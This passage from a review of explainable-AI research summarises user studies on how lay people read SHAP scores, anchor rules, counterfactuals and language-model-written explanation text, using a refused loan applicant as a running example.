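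Most studies rely on questionnaires instead, as Röber and colleagues point out, and the results are mixed. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Trust ratings from 213 people rose with visual, rule-based and ordinary-language explanations, with no significant difference between the three. Ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not rise as consistently. In Delaunay's experiments, the type of explanation alone had no significant effect on trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 62.5% of 128 participants wrote that machine-written text about explanation charts had improved their understanding, their trust or both.

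### Longer rules can seem more plausible

A short explanation may also be less convincing because it is short. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) compared short and long rules that led to the same conclusion and were mostly about equally accurate. In one pair, the short rule classed a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long rule used its gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore print color.

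Online workers made 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible, covering 158 pairs. In this table, a positive correlation means that people tended to prefer the longer rule:

| Subject of the rules | Correlation | With extra questions about "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Movie ratings | −0.01 | Not reported |
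| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The preference for longer rules was significant for cities and mushrooms, and there was no significant preference for shorter rules on any subject.

Part of the reason may be that people misunderstand "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting everyone in either group. A loan applicant who read "missed payment and high debt" the same way would think the rule covered everyone with either problem, which would be 75% of applicants instead of 25%.

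Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the comparison with workers who had passed extra questions about the logical meaning of "and". They report that the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. The extra questions also raised the entry test's failure rate from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining workers may have been more careful readers in general.

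Longer rules are also more likely to include a feature that looks relevant. People found mushroom rules more plausible when the most relevant-looking feature had a higher relevance score (correlation 0.27), but not when the average score across all features was higher (−0.11). One convincing feature may therefore lead people to accept several weak ones.

In another experiment, workers saw how many movies each rule covered and how often it was right, but this helped only partly. One short rule was right about 518 of 995 movies (52%), and its longer partner about 29 of 55 (53%). The percentages are almost the same, but the first is much more reliable because it comes from far more movies. Across all the pairs, people preferred rules with higher percentages and largely ignored the number of movies. Readers of an anchor might likewise pay attention to its precision and overlook its narrow coverage.

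Fürnkranz and colleagues studied rules learned from data, not explanations of a model's decisions. The rules in each pair were about equally good, so the preference for longer ones is no reason to trust longer rules more. But it suggests that cutting an anchor to one condition could make some readers less willing to believe it.

### When a full explanation is less convincing

Extra detail can have the opposite effect. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations of two software agents, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Such agents choose their actions based on explicit beliefs and goals, so an explanation can list the ones that led to an action.

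A full explanation listed all the agent's relevant beliefs and goals. A contrastive one included only those that explained why the agent had not done something else. For example, when the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I do not have a mixer". The full version added two goals, making pancake mix and making pancakes.

Winikoff analyzed 104 responses from participants who saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 to 3.17 with full ones. Both differences were significant.

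Without explanations, median trust was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Winikoff writes that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but the difference was not significant. In two of the six scenarios, however, people given full explanations were significantly less likely than those given none to believe that the agent had done the right thing. Contrastive explanations didn't significantly increase trust compared with none either, so their main benefit may have been to avoid the harm done by full explanations.

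In the same two scenarios, people who compared the explanations directly preferred the full version to the contrastive one. When the robot flipped a pancake in one scenario, the contrastive explanation mentioned only that it had a spatula, not that the first side was ready. People may want a complete explanation even when it makes them more doubtful.

The content of the full explanations may have been as much of a problem as their length. In the other scenario, the drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station. The full explanation ended by saying that the drone had received no new requests, which a reader could easily take as a contradiction. The contrastive explanations were also short because they answered a more specific question. Keeping only the three largest SHAP scores doesn't make the question more specific, so the result may not apply to shortened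 lists of scores.

People who trusted technology more in general also tended to trust the robot more (correlation of 0.52) and the drone more (0.38).

The effect of an explanation on trust may also depend on whether people expected the decision. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which explanations made little difference when the decision was what people expected. When it wasn't, moderately detailed explanations increased trust, while very detailed ones could reduce it. This second case would include an applicant who was refused a loan she expected to get.

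### Longer answers from chatbots

The clearest evidence that length itself persuades people comes from chatbot text, not from SHAP or Anchors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that each answer from three older language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) was correct. To test length, they showed 179 people a long explanation, a short one, or only the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

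People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The added confidence wasn't earned, because the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

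These participants usually couldn't check the content. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than it was (33% versus 39%). In Winikoff's experiment, people knew the situation and could easily judge whether a reason was obvious or out of place. This difference may explain why extra text had opposite effects in the two studies. A refused applicant is in between, because she can check her own debts but not how the model used them.

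The content of the text made more difference to the quality of people's judgments. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an uncertain answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations giving points for and against an answer made lay people less likely to accept a wrong one.

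A SHAP list can do something similar, but only if the designer doesn't cut the negative scores.

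## When do readers misread explanations or ignore them?

Lay readers usually understand what an explanation states. They make mistakes when they want to know something it leaves out, because they tend to guess without noticing. Others skip the explanation, or read it and keep their existing beliefs.

### Misreading by omission

Suppose the refused applicant receives the rule "if there is a missed payment and high debt, the model refuses". The rule is right about everyone it covers, but because it doesn't mention her short time in the job, she may conclude that this doesn't matter and that paying off her debts would get her the loan. Both conclusions are wrong because the model also refuses anyone with a missed payment and a short time in the job.

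She has assumed that the model doesn't use a feature missing from the rule, and she has read "if" as "only if". Both mistakes are understandable, because when a person explains a refusal, the listener can normally assume that the stated reasons are the ones that matter and that addressing them would help. A complete list of SHAP scores would at least show her that time in the job counted, but the score for debt would still look like advice to pay it off.

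Some readers of anchors mistakenly think the model considers only the features in the rule. In *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Meza Martínez (2023) interviewed 22 people, mostly students, who had just compared four kinds of explanation for bank loan decisions. Six made this mistake and criticized the system for being too strict or specific. One thought a system that followed such simple rules wasn't AI at all. Two complained of loopholes: if the rule for an approved applicant listed only his account balance and the purpose of the loan, he could presumably lose his job and still be eligible.

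Meza Martínez counts the loophole as a misreading too, but it is close to what an anchor means for the applicants it covers. The mistake is to think that the unlisted features don't affect the model's decision for any applicant. In the loan example, time in the job makes no difference to an applicant with a missed payment and high debt, but it decides the outcome for one with a missed payment and low debt. Designers can also encourage people to read anchors too strictly. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Designing Local Model-agnostic Explanation Representations*, a web page about the same research, describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to other features "cannot change" the recommendation, although anchors allow exceptions.

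### Reading more than the explanation contains

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* tested 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease, using measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four explanations:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
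- a "decision surface", which showed how one person's prediction would change if two of the features changed
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as a decision tree or a formula

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart, for example, showed whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because it didn't include the direction of each feature's effect.

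| Explanation | Right about what it stated | Recognized what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. The models were simple enough to explain exactly, so inaccurate explanations can't have caused the mistakes. (Figures with "about" are approximations derived from the study's regression results.)

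Readers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood an explanation. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people who judged it correctly were more confident than people who didn't. When it didn't give enough information, people who wrongly thought they could judge the statement were more confident than those who realized they couldn't. This reversal was significant for the feature importance chart and for the model itself, but not for the other two.

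The study concludes that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading, but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. Each type of explanation had its own questions, and only counterfactuals clearly did better than the rest at making people aware of what was missing. People found the model itself hard to understand and still read too much into it. They could also answer some questions from everyday knowledge. Many adults believe that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so they may have answered "true" without using the chart. A safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation states doesn't protect people from reading too much into it.

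That chart covered the whole model, but people make similar mistakes with local SHAP scores. In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues asked nine lay people four questions about one applicant for a higher credit limit. Participants could answer two of them from the SHAP scores: which features had the biggest impact, and whether each one had raised or lowered the applicant's score. They generally got these right. But four of the nine also used the scores to predict what would happen if a feature's value increased, and three used them as advice on what to change. One reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them".

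Counterfactuals produced the opposite mistake. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the suggested changes had mattered most. The refused applicant's missed payment has a SHAP value more than five times that of either her debt or her time in the job. But if she learned that low debt and a long time in the job would together get her the loan, she might think that these two features were the main reasons for the refusal.

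### When a test corrects the feeling of understanding

People often believe they understand how something like a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in readers of SHAP scores.

The model used 100 decision trees and seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with values that raised the predicted risk in red and values that lowered it in blue. They could call up more requests or invent one and see the model's prediction. Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and another 107, nearly all with university degrees, took part online without a moderator. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

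Participants repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the features, 4 meant they understood the features' relative importance, and 7 meant they understood the effects of individual values and how features interacted.

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
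| After describing in writing how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their test results, 25 of the 40 moderated participants (63%) and 77 of the 107 online participants (72%) gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the scores. The lower ratings were reasonable, since the moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86.

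The two groups lost confidence at different points. In the moderated group, ratings fell significantly as soon as people had to write down how the model worked. In the online group, they hardly changed until people saw how many answers they had got wrong. Online participants had explored the scores for 3.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group, and Chromik and colleagues suggest that the online participants were thinking less carefully. Applicants who read a refusal letter at home have no moderator or test to correct them.

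Disappointment with a low test score could explain part of the final drop, but not the earlier one in the moderated group. It is less clear how much of the illusion came from SHAP. The online participants already rated themselves at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, which by the scale's definition meant they thought they knew the features' relative importance. Seeing the SHAP scores raised this rating by 0.42 points. No group took the test without first seeing the SHAP scores, so the experiment can't show how much of that increase was justified.

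### Noticing an unfair model

People who can read an explanation may still overlook what is wrong with the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* tested whether non-experts would notice that a loan model favored men. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it recommended loans for 24% of the men in a test set and 1.4% of the women.

In the first part of the study, six groups of about 73 people each saw a different display of the same seven cases. Kaufman and colleagues gave the displays the same order of features and the same contribution values as far as they could, so the comparison is mainly between ways of showing an explanation and not between ways of computing one. Here are the average scores for five of the six displays:

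| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Charts of what would happen if one feature changed | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The type of display had a significant effect on all three measures. People perceived less bias with Anchors and with the what-if charts, neither of which directly shows how much each feature counted. An anchor can also leave out sex if other conditions are enough to secure the output. A woman who received such a rule could not tell that a man with the same record might have got the loan.

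Anchors scored low on comprehension partly because the questions asked about the size and direction of each feature's effect, and an Anchors rule gives neither. Perceived bias was higher with the force plot than with the other SHAP plot. Both plots show the same numbers, so a real difference would have to come from how they are drawn, but the overall test doesn't establish that these two plots differ.

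The measure of perceived bias is imperfect too. For each case, participants said whether the model was fair, whether it included potentially discriminating factors, and whether it used all the features it should and no unnecessary ones. Someone who thought a lender should look at credit history would have added to the bias score even if they hadn't noticed anything about sex. One of the seven cases also made the bias unusually easy to see, because it showed a man and a woman side by side who differed only in sex, and only one of them got a loan. A real applicant, who sees only her own case, couldn't make that comparison.

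In later experiments, Kaufman and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Adding explicit contribution values to the what-if charts raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. In another experiment, they kept the unfair model but made its display busier by adding charts that appeared when people moved the mouse over a feature. Compared with a simplified display, this lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20, with almost no effect on comprehension. A lender could therefore make an unfair model look better either by leaving out contribution values or by adding extra charts.

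People's own interests affected perceived bias much more than any display did. Perceived bias was almost one standard deviation lower when participants expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it would be right to refuse them.

People may not object to an unfair feature even when an explanation shows it. Meza Martínez also ran two experiments in which a loan advice system favored men and its LIME explanations listed gender as an influence. Participants did not automatically see the system as biased. Their reaction depended on how conscious they were of discrimination against women, and some who were less conscious of it found the recommendations plausible.

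### Not looking, not believing and not needing

If an explanation has no effect on a decision, the person may not have looked at it, may have read it without believing it, or may not have needed it. Researchers can't tell these cases apart if they record only the final decision.

Eye-tracking can at least show whether people looked at an explanation. Before his interviews, Meza Martínez recorded participants' eye movements as they evaluated explanations of loan decisions from LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DICE, which produces counterfactuals. He analyzed data from 19 people. LIME and SHAP displays showed six features each. The anchors averaged 4.75 conditions for rejected applicants and 2 for approved ones, and each DICE display offered three alternative sets of changes.

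People spent less time on the short anchors for approved applicants than on most of the longer displays. With DICE, they paid less attention to the third set of changes than to the first two, and had to keep looking back at a table of the applicant's details. They concentrated more on the top features with LIME than with SHAP. These results suggest that people pay less attention to items at the end of a long display, but looking at an item for less time doesn't mean they understand it less.

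Participants didn't clearly favor the shortest display. Average satisfaction was 5.6 for SHAP, 5.1 for Anchors, 5.0 for LIME and 4.5 for DICE, and average usefulness was 7.1 for SHAP but only 5.1 for Anchors. No difference between any two displays was significant. The rankings are hard to interpret because the dissertation gives opposite directions for the scale in two places, though its discussion treats Anchors as the least preferred. The University of Duisburg-Essen page sums up the research by saying that users "do not necessarily prefer simple explanations". With 19 people, the experiment could show little more than the absence of a clear preference. It also can't show how often people ignore explanations in ordinary life, since the participants' task was to evaluate them.

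People can look at an explanation without using it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that explanations drew people's gaze but did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. Three participants missed the explanations entirely, and two found them too text-heavy. Four others linked them to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. The study suggests that people were reassured by the presence of an explanation without evaluating its content.

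*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* provides the clearest evidence that people skip explanations. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. After making a first choice, participants could switch to the AI's suggestion. Most also saw with it which features had influenced the AI, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

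Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in some of the explanations, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They still cared about the task, though. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, and those who took less than two seconds over the final choice did no worse than those who took longer.

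Many participants probably didn't need the explanation. The AI was right about 73% of the time, so they could have improved by following its suggestions. They also spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed, so people had little reason to read on. The 87% figure therefore probably overstates how often they would miss something important in a harder case.

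Skipping an explanation because the AI agrees with the reader saves time, but it is risky when both are wrong. A loan officer who has already decided to refuse an applicant won't look closely at the model's reasons, even though they might reveal an error in her records. The applicant is more likely to read them because the decision went against her.

Some readers understand at least part of an explanation but don't believe it. In the loan interviews, about a third of Meza Martínez's participants were surprised that having paid back all previous loans counted against an applicant. One said they had never understood why the system always treated this as negative. The reason may be that 68% of applicants with this history got a loan in the data, compared with 70% of all applicants, so the feature could count slightly against an applicant when the comparison is with the average. An explanation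 that leaves out this comparison makes the model look unreasonable.

Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study reacted similarly. Some assumed that having more dependents would always push the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. This disbelief may be healthy, because a strange pattern can be a sign of a bad model, but it can also come from a wrong assumption about how models work. Either way, a larger or more prominent explanation would not help these participants, although it might help people who had missed it.

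### Covering the gaps with a second explanation

One proposed remedy for misreading is to add a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. Feature scores show that cholesterol contributed most, so the patient may think that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise were the main causes of the prediction, and the scores correct that impression.

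The second explanation should add something new without repeating too much of the first. The proposal expresses this as

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, $I(X;Y)$ is the amount it shares with the first, and $IG(Y,X)$ is what it adds. The largest gain would come from two explanations with nothing in common, but readers might then fail to connect them, so some overlap is desirable. The proposal doesn't give a single way of measuring $H$, which could depend on the length of an explanation, the number of features or the number of new concepts. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide for designers than as a calculation.

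The refused applicant could see the rule "missed payment and high debt" alongside the changes that would get her the loan: either no missed payment, or both low debt and a long time in the job. That would correct both of her mistakes if she connected the two explanations.

The 2025 proposal left tests with users to future work. When Xuan and colleagues carried them out in 2026, extra explanations alone often failed to correct misunderstandings. Their nine interviewees studied SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a set of what-if curves one at a time, then saw all three together. Together, the three contained the answer to every question, but people tended to stick with their favorite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One interviewee misjudged a feature's contribution from its curve, then took the feature's absence from the counterfactual as further support. A chatbot that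 answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct such mistakes either, because it never explained why people's earlier conclusions were unfounded.

Research on misconceptions also shows that people are more likely to give up a false belief if someone identifies it, explains why it is wrong and offers a better account than if they only hear the correct information. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When a user's question goes beyond the current explanation, the chatbot first says why that explanation can't answer it, then provides one that can.

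In an online study with 316 people, this version made participants significantly better at recognizing which conclusions an explanation didn't support, both for feature scores and for what-if curves. The evidence so far therefore supports adding a second explanation and clearly stating what the first can't show. But this evidence comes from a chatbot that could respond to each person's question, while someone writing a refusal letter would have to guess in advance which mistakes the applicant was likely to make.

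## Does better wording help more than a shorter list?

Adding context to an explanation makes people more satisfied with it and more confident that they understand it. Few of the experiments tested people's understanding, so it is much less clear that they do understand more.

Suppose the refused applicant's letter gives all three of her SHAP values, and its designer thinks this is too hard to read. The designer could keep only the value for the missed payment, or keep all three and explain them, for example by adding that paying off her debts alone would not get her the loan.

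Rago and colleagues' cancer-risk study and Delaunay's experiments both compared charts with text, with mixed results. The text mostly repeated what the charts showed, so these comparisons mainly tested a change of format rather than the addition of context in this sense.

### Adding context to SHAP scores

For the doctoral thesis *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) designed a web page for people who had just received a car insurance quote. SHAP calculated how much each detail about the customer had raised or lowered the price, and the page showed each detail on its own card. Bove then tested two additions to the page.

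The first was context. An introduction explained how the system set prices and how to read the cards. Each card had a note from an insurance expert on how the feature shown can affect prices in general. An extra card told customers that their gender had not affected the price, because people might otherwise assume it had.

The second addition let customers reorder the cards, for example to see first the features they could change, and open a page showing what the price would have been with a different value for a feature. A customer quoted €187 might learn that the price would have been €144 with one car and €237 with another. The page warned that such examples weren't fully realistic, because a different car would usually also have a different market value.

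Eighty lay people each used one of four versions of the page: the scores alone, with one of the two additions, or with both. They then rated their satisfaction and answered questions that had a correct answer, such as whether the scores would apply to other customers.

Both additions made people more satisfied. Context also improved their test scores, but the gain fell just short of statistical significance. Bove found no sign that the two additions reinforced each other. She writes in her abstract that both improved the "intelligibility" of the explanations, which she defines as understanding and satisfaction together, but her results support this only for satisfaction. With 80 people divided among four versions, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in understanding.

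A warning that the scores apply to only one person would also help in the loan example. A short time in the job counted much more heavily against the man with low debt than against the refused applicant, so neither can learn much from the other's letter.

Exploration would answer some of her questions directly. If she tried either a lower debt or a longer time in the job, she would see that the lender would still refuse her. But Bove's page changed only one feature at a time, so she would never discover that changing both would get her the loan.

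### Letting a language model explain the chart

Bove relied on experts to write the context. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) had a language model write it. Their software sends SHAP scores and charts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with plain names for the features, descriptions of what they measure, and the purpose of the model being explained. The designer also chooses the language and whether the text is for the general public or experts. Each explanation takes about 15 seconds and costs less than two cents.

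They tested it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five lay people and two doctors rated three versions from 1 to 5 on statements such as "The explanation was clear and easy to comprehend". They produced the generic text by asking the language model to explain the chart without any background information.

| Explanation | Lay people (5) | Doctors (2) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
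| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with contextual text | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The lay people's ratings roughly doubled, but with the best text they were still only about as high as the doctors' ratings of the bare chart. The doctors preferred concise text to more detail. Some participants also valued getting the explanation in their own language, which may matter more to many readers than whether it lists three features or five.

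Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, and Dwiyanti and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. None of the questions had a right answer. Lay people's confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 with the bare chart to 3.8 with the contextual text. Their agreement that the explanation had helped them understand the decision rose less, from 1.8 to 3.2.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* describes a much larger experiment, run in August 2026. It used seven kinds of chart, including a SHAP chart of one patient's risk of death, a LIME chart of heart attack risk, and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a text for each chart explaining what type of chart it was, how to read it, what it showed in this case, and what that meant in practice. The 128 online participants rated every chart with and without its text.

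On a five-point scale, the texts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose by 0.19 to 0.53 points for all seven charts. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results.

Each of these ratings came from a single statement, which for understanding was "I understand how the model works". Four of the seven charts explained only one case, and nobody can learn how the model works from one case, however good the text. A participant who agreed more strongly after reading about a single patient may simply have become overconfident.

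Reading times are another reason for caution. People spent only about 5% longer on pages that included the six-part texts, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them the effort of working out the chart, or they may have skimmed it and felt reassured that it was there.

People whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, and this link statistically accounted for almost all of the increase in trust. The researchers suggest that the text may have helped people understand the chart, or that its logical tone may have given them an illusion of understanding. Chromik and colleagues found signs of such an illusion in readers of SHAP scores, whose ratings of their own understanding fell once they took a test. The 2026 experiment had no test, so it can't distinguish between the two interpretations. Its researchers recommend adding comprehension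 questions, error-finding tasks, and measures of reliance.

The participants were not typical lay readers either, since 59% said they used tools for explaining AI at least once a week. Less frequent users gained more from the text, so a refused applicant might feel even better informed by it without necessarily being better informed.

### Claims that the scores don't support

A language model can make a chart easier to read, but it can also add things that the chart doesn't show. In Dwiyanti and colleagues' example, a patient's high level of the liver enzyme GGT had a SHAP value of +0.20, which means that it raised the predicted risk of disease. The language model, GPT-4o, added that the level suggested liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". It presented a general medical fact as part of the explanation for this patient, though the prediction model had no information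 about alcohol.

The equivalent in a refusal letter would be "your missed payment suggests that you have trouble managing money". The score of 0.458 means only that the missed payment moved the model's output towards refusal. A missed payment recorded by mistake would produce the same score. An applicant who read the sentence could not tell which part came from the lender's model and which from the language model.

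The added material can be true and still distort people's judgment. For the 2026 experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any improvements in accuracy that the original studies had reported. The circuit board text therefore ended with the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a reason to trust such systems in general, but it doesn't help anyone read this heatmap or judge whether this board is faulty. The circuit board was one of the two cases with the largest gains in perceived understanding and trust. Those gains may have nothing to do with the accuracy figures, since the differences between the seven cases were not significant, but a fairer test would have left the figures out.

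Language models can also misread the chart. Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the baseline with the prediction for the person in question. In the loan example, this would mean telling the refused applicant that the model's output for her was 0.375 instead of 1. Dwiyanti and colleagues now define both terms in their instructions and include a reminder that a prediction is not a diagnosis. This should reduce such errors, but they didn't measure how many remained. Pratama and Tseng also found misread scores when they audited a credit explanation.

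A lender can avoid invented claims by using a fixed template. For instance, a program could list the features that counted towards refusal, largest effect first, and then those that counted against it. The text would be duller than a language model's, and it would help the applicant only if she knew what the features meant.

### Choosing features that people understand

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, start with the features instead of the text. If a model uses measurements unknown outside the industry, its explanations will be hard to follow however they are worded. Before training the model, they therefore ask people to rate the features, and they prefer those with high ratings.

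The ratings come from a questionnaire with eight statements about each numerical feature and nine about each categorical one. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and the average is the feature's understandability. For a credit score, the statements include "I know what this feature measures", one about whether it is easy to tell if a value is high or low, and "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". People who understand a feature can therefore give it a low rating because they object to its use. A lender that used the questionnaire might end up with features that sound fair but that applicants don't necessarily understand.

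To balance understandability against accuracy, Rossberg and colleagues first select the ten features most useful for prediction, then keep the five of those that people understand best. They didn't test the resulting explanations on users in the first paper.

The same team's second paper, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), used the method to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company and which people smoked. This time, the first step kept nine features for predicting which customers would leave and eight for predicting who smoked. The table compares the resulting models with models that used the five most informative features, regardless of how well people understood them. It reports balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two possible outcomes.

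| Features in the model | Customers: understandability | Customers: accuracy | Smokers: understandability | Smokers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most informative | 3.96 | 75.35% | 3.54 | 75.40% |
| Five informative and understandable | 4.16 | 75.25% | 3.79 | 75.54% |

Choosing more familiar features had almost no downside. For smokers, age and weight replaced the enzyme GTP and serum creatinine, while height, gender and hemoglobin stayed.

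Models with only five features were less accurate on the smoking data. With all 24 features, the same type of model averaged 83.1%, almost eight percentage points higher, though the comparison is approximate because the settings differed somewhat. On the customer data, the model with all 19 features did slightly worse than the models with five. A lender that simplified its model this way could give explanations that leave nothing out, but it might also make more wrong decisions.

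The program computed SHAP values for each case and used them to fill in a template. One explanation attributes the prediction that a customer would leave to a monthly contract, a fiber-optic connection, no technical support and high monthly charges, and lists low total charges as a factor that counted against it. It names all five features but doesn't give their SHAP values.

In one part of the user test, 59 people rated explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for customers and 0.08 points higher for smokers, but neither difference was significant. In the other part, 60 people saw two explanations of the same case side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for customers and 200 of 300 for smokers. After allowing for differences between participants,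 Rossberg and colleagues estimate the chance of this choice at 64.5% for customers and about 71.5% for smokers, both significantly above 50%.

People therefore noticed the difference when they could compare explanations, but it was too small to show up reliably when they rated each one separately. An applicant who receives one letter has nothing to compare it with. These results also measure only perceived understanding, and each pair of explanations described two different models. Recognizing a familiar word is a necessary first step, but someone who preferred "weight" to "serum creatinine" might still be unable to predict either model's output.

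The method could help with problems like the one in Pratama and Tseng's credit model, where the loan grade concealed the effect of earlier defaults. If applicants gave the grade a low rating because they didn't know what went into it, the lender would have a reason to use the defaults directly.

### Who writes the explanation

All these improvements depend on someone knowing what the reader needs, and in most companies that person is a developer. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied how well developers do this job. They ran two experiments with 194 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Most had some experience as data scientists, and about half had worked or done research as software engineers.

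In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), the students had to explain a device that photographs a patient's eye and grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics or patients' homes. The students had received several hours of teaching on explanation methods, and the assignment took about eight hours. In the first experiment, each of the 124 participants wrote one explanation of the device in general and two of individual diagnoses.

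Nahar and colleagues gave these students different policies to follow. Some received one sentence requiring clear and accessible explanations. Others also received a detailed list of requirements, such as describing the device's limitations and writing for untrained readers at an eighth-grade level. Some policies stated a purpose, either preserving people's dignity or helping people work with AI.

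The differences between the policies had little effect. Almost all the explanations of individual diagnoses marked areas on the photograph of the eye, and 63% used Anchors to choose the areas, probably because the course had taught it. The students often didn't explain what the marks meant, so a patient would see only a photograph with some patches highlighted. One student gave the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

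In the second experiment, the other 70 students all received the detailed policy, knew they were writing for nurses and patients, and had grades that depended on following the policy. They met more of the requirements, and more of them explained how the device fitted into a clinic's work, especially in the explanations for nurses. But the language hardly improved. Across both experiments, Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the students' work would be incomprehensible to anyone without machine learning expertise. Only four explanations for patients reached the required reading level.

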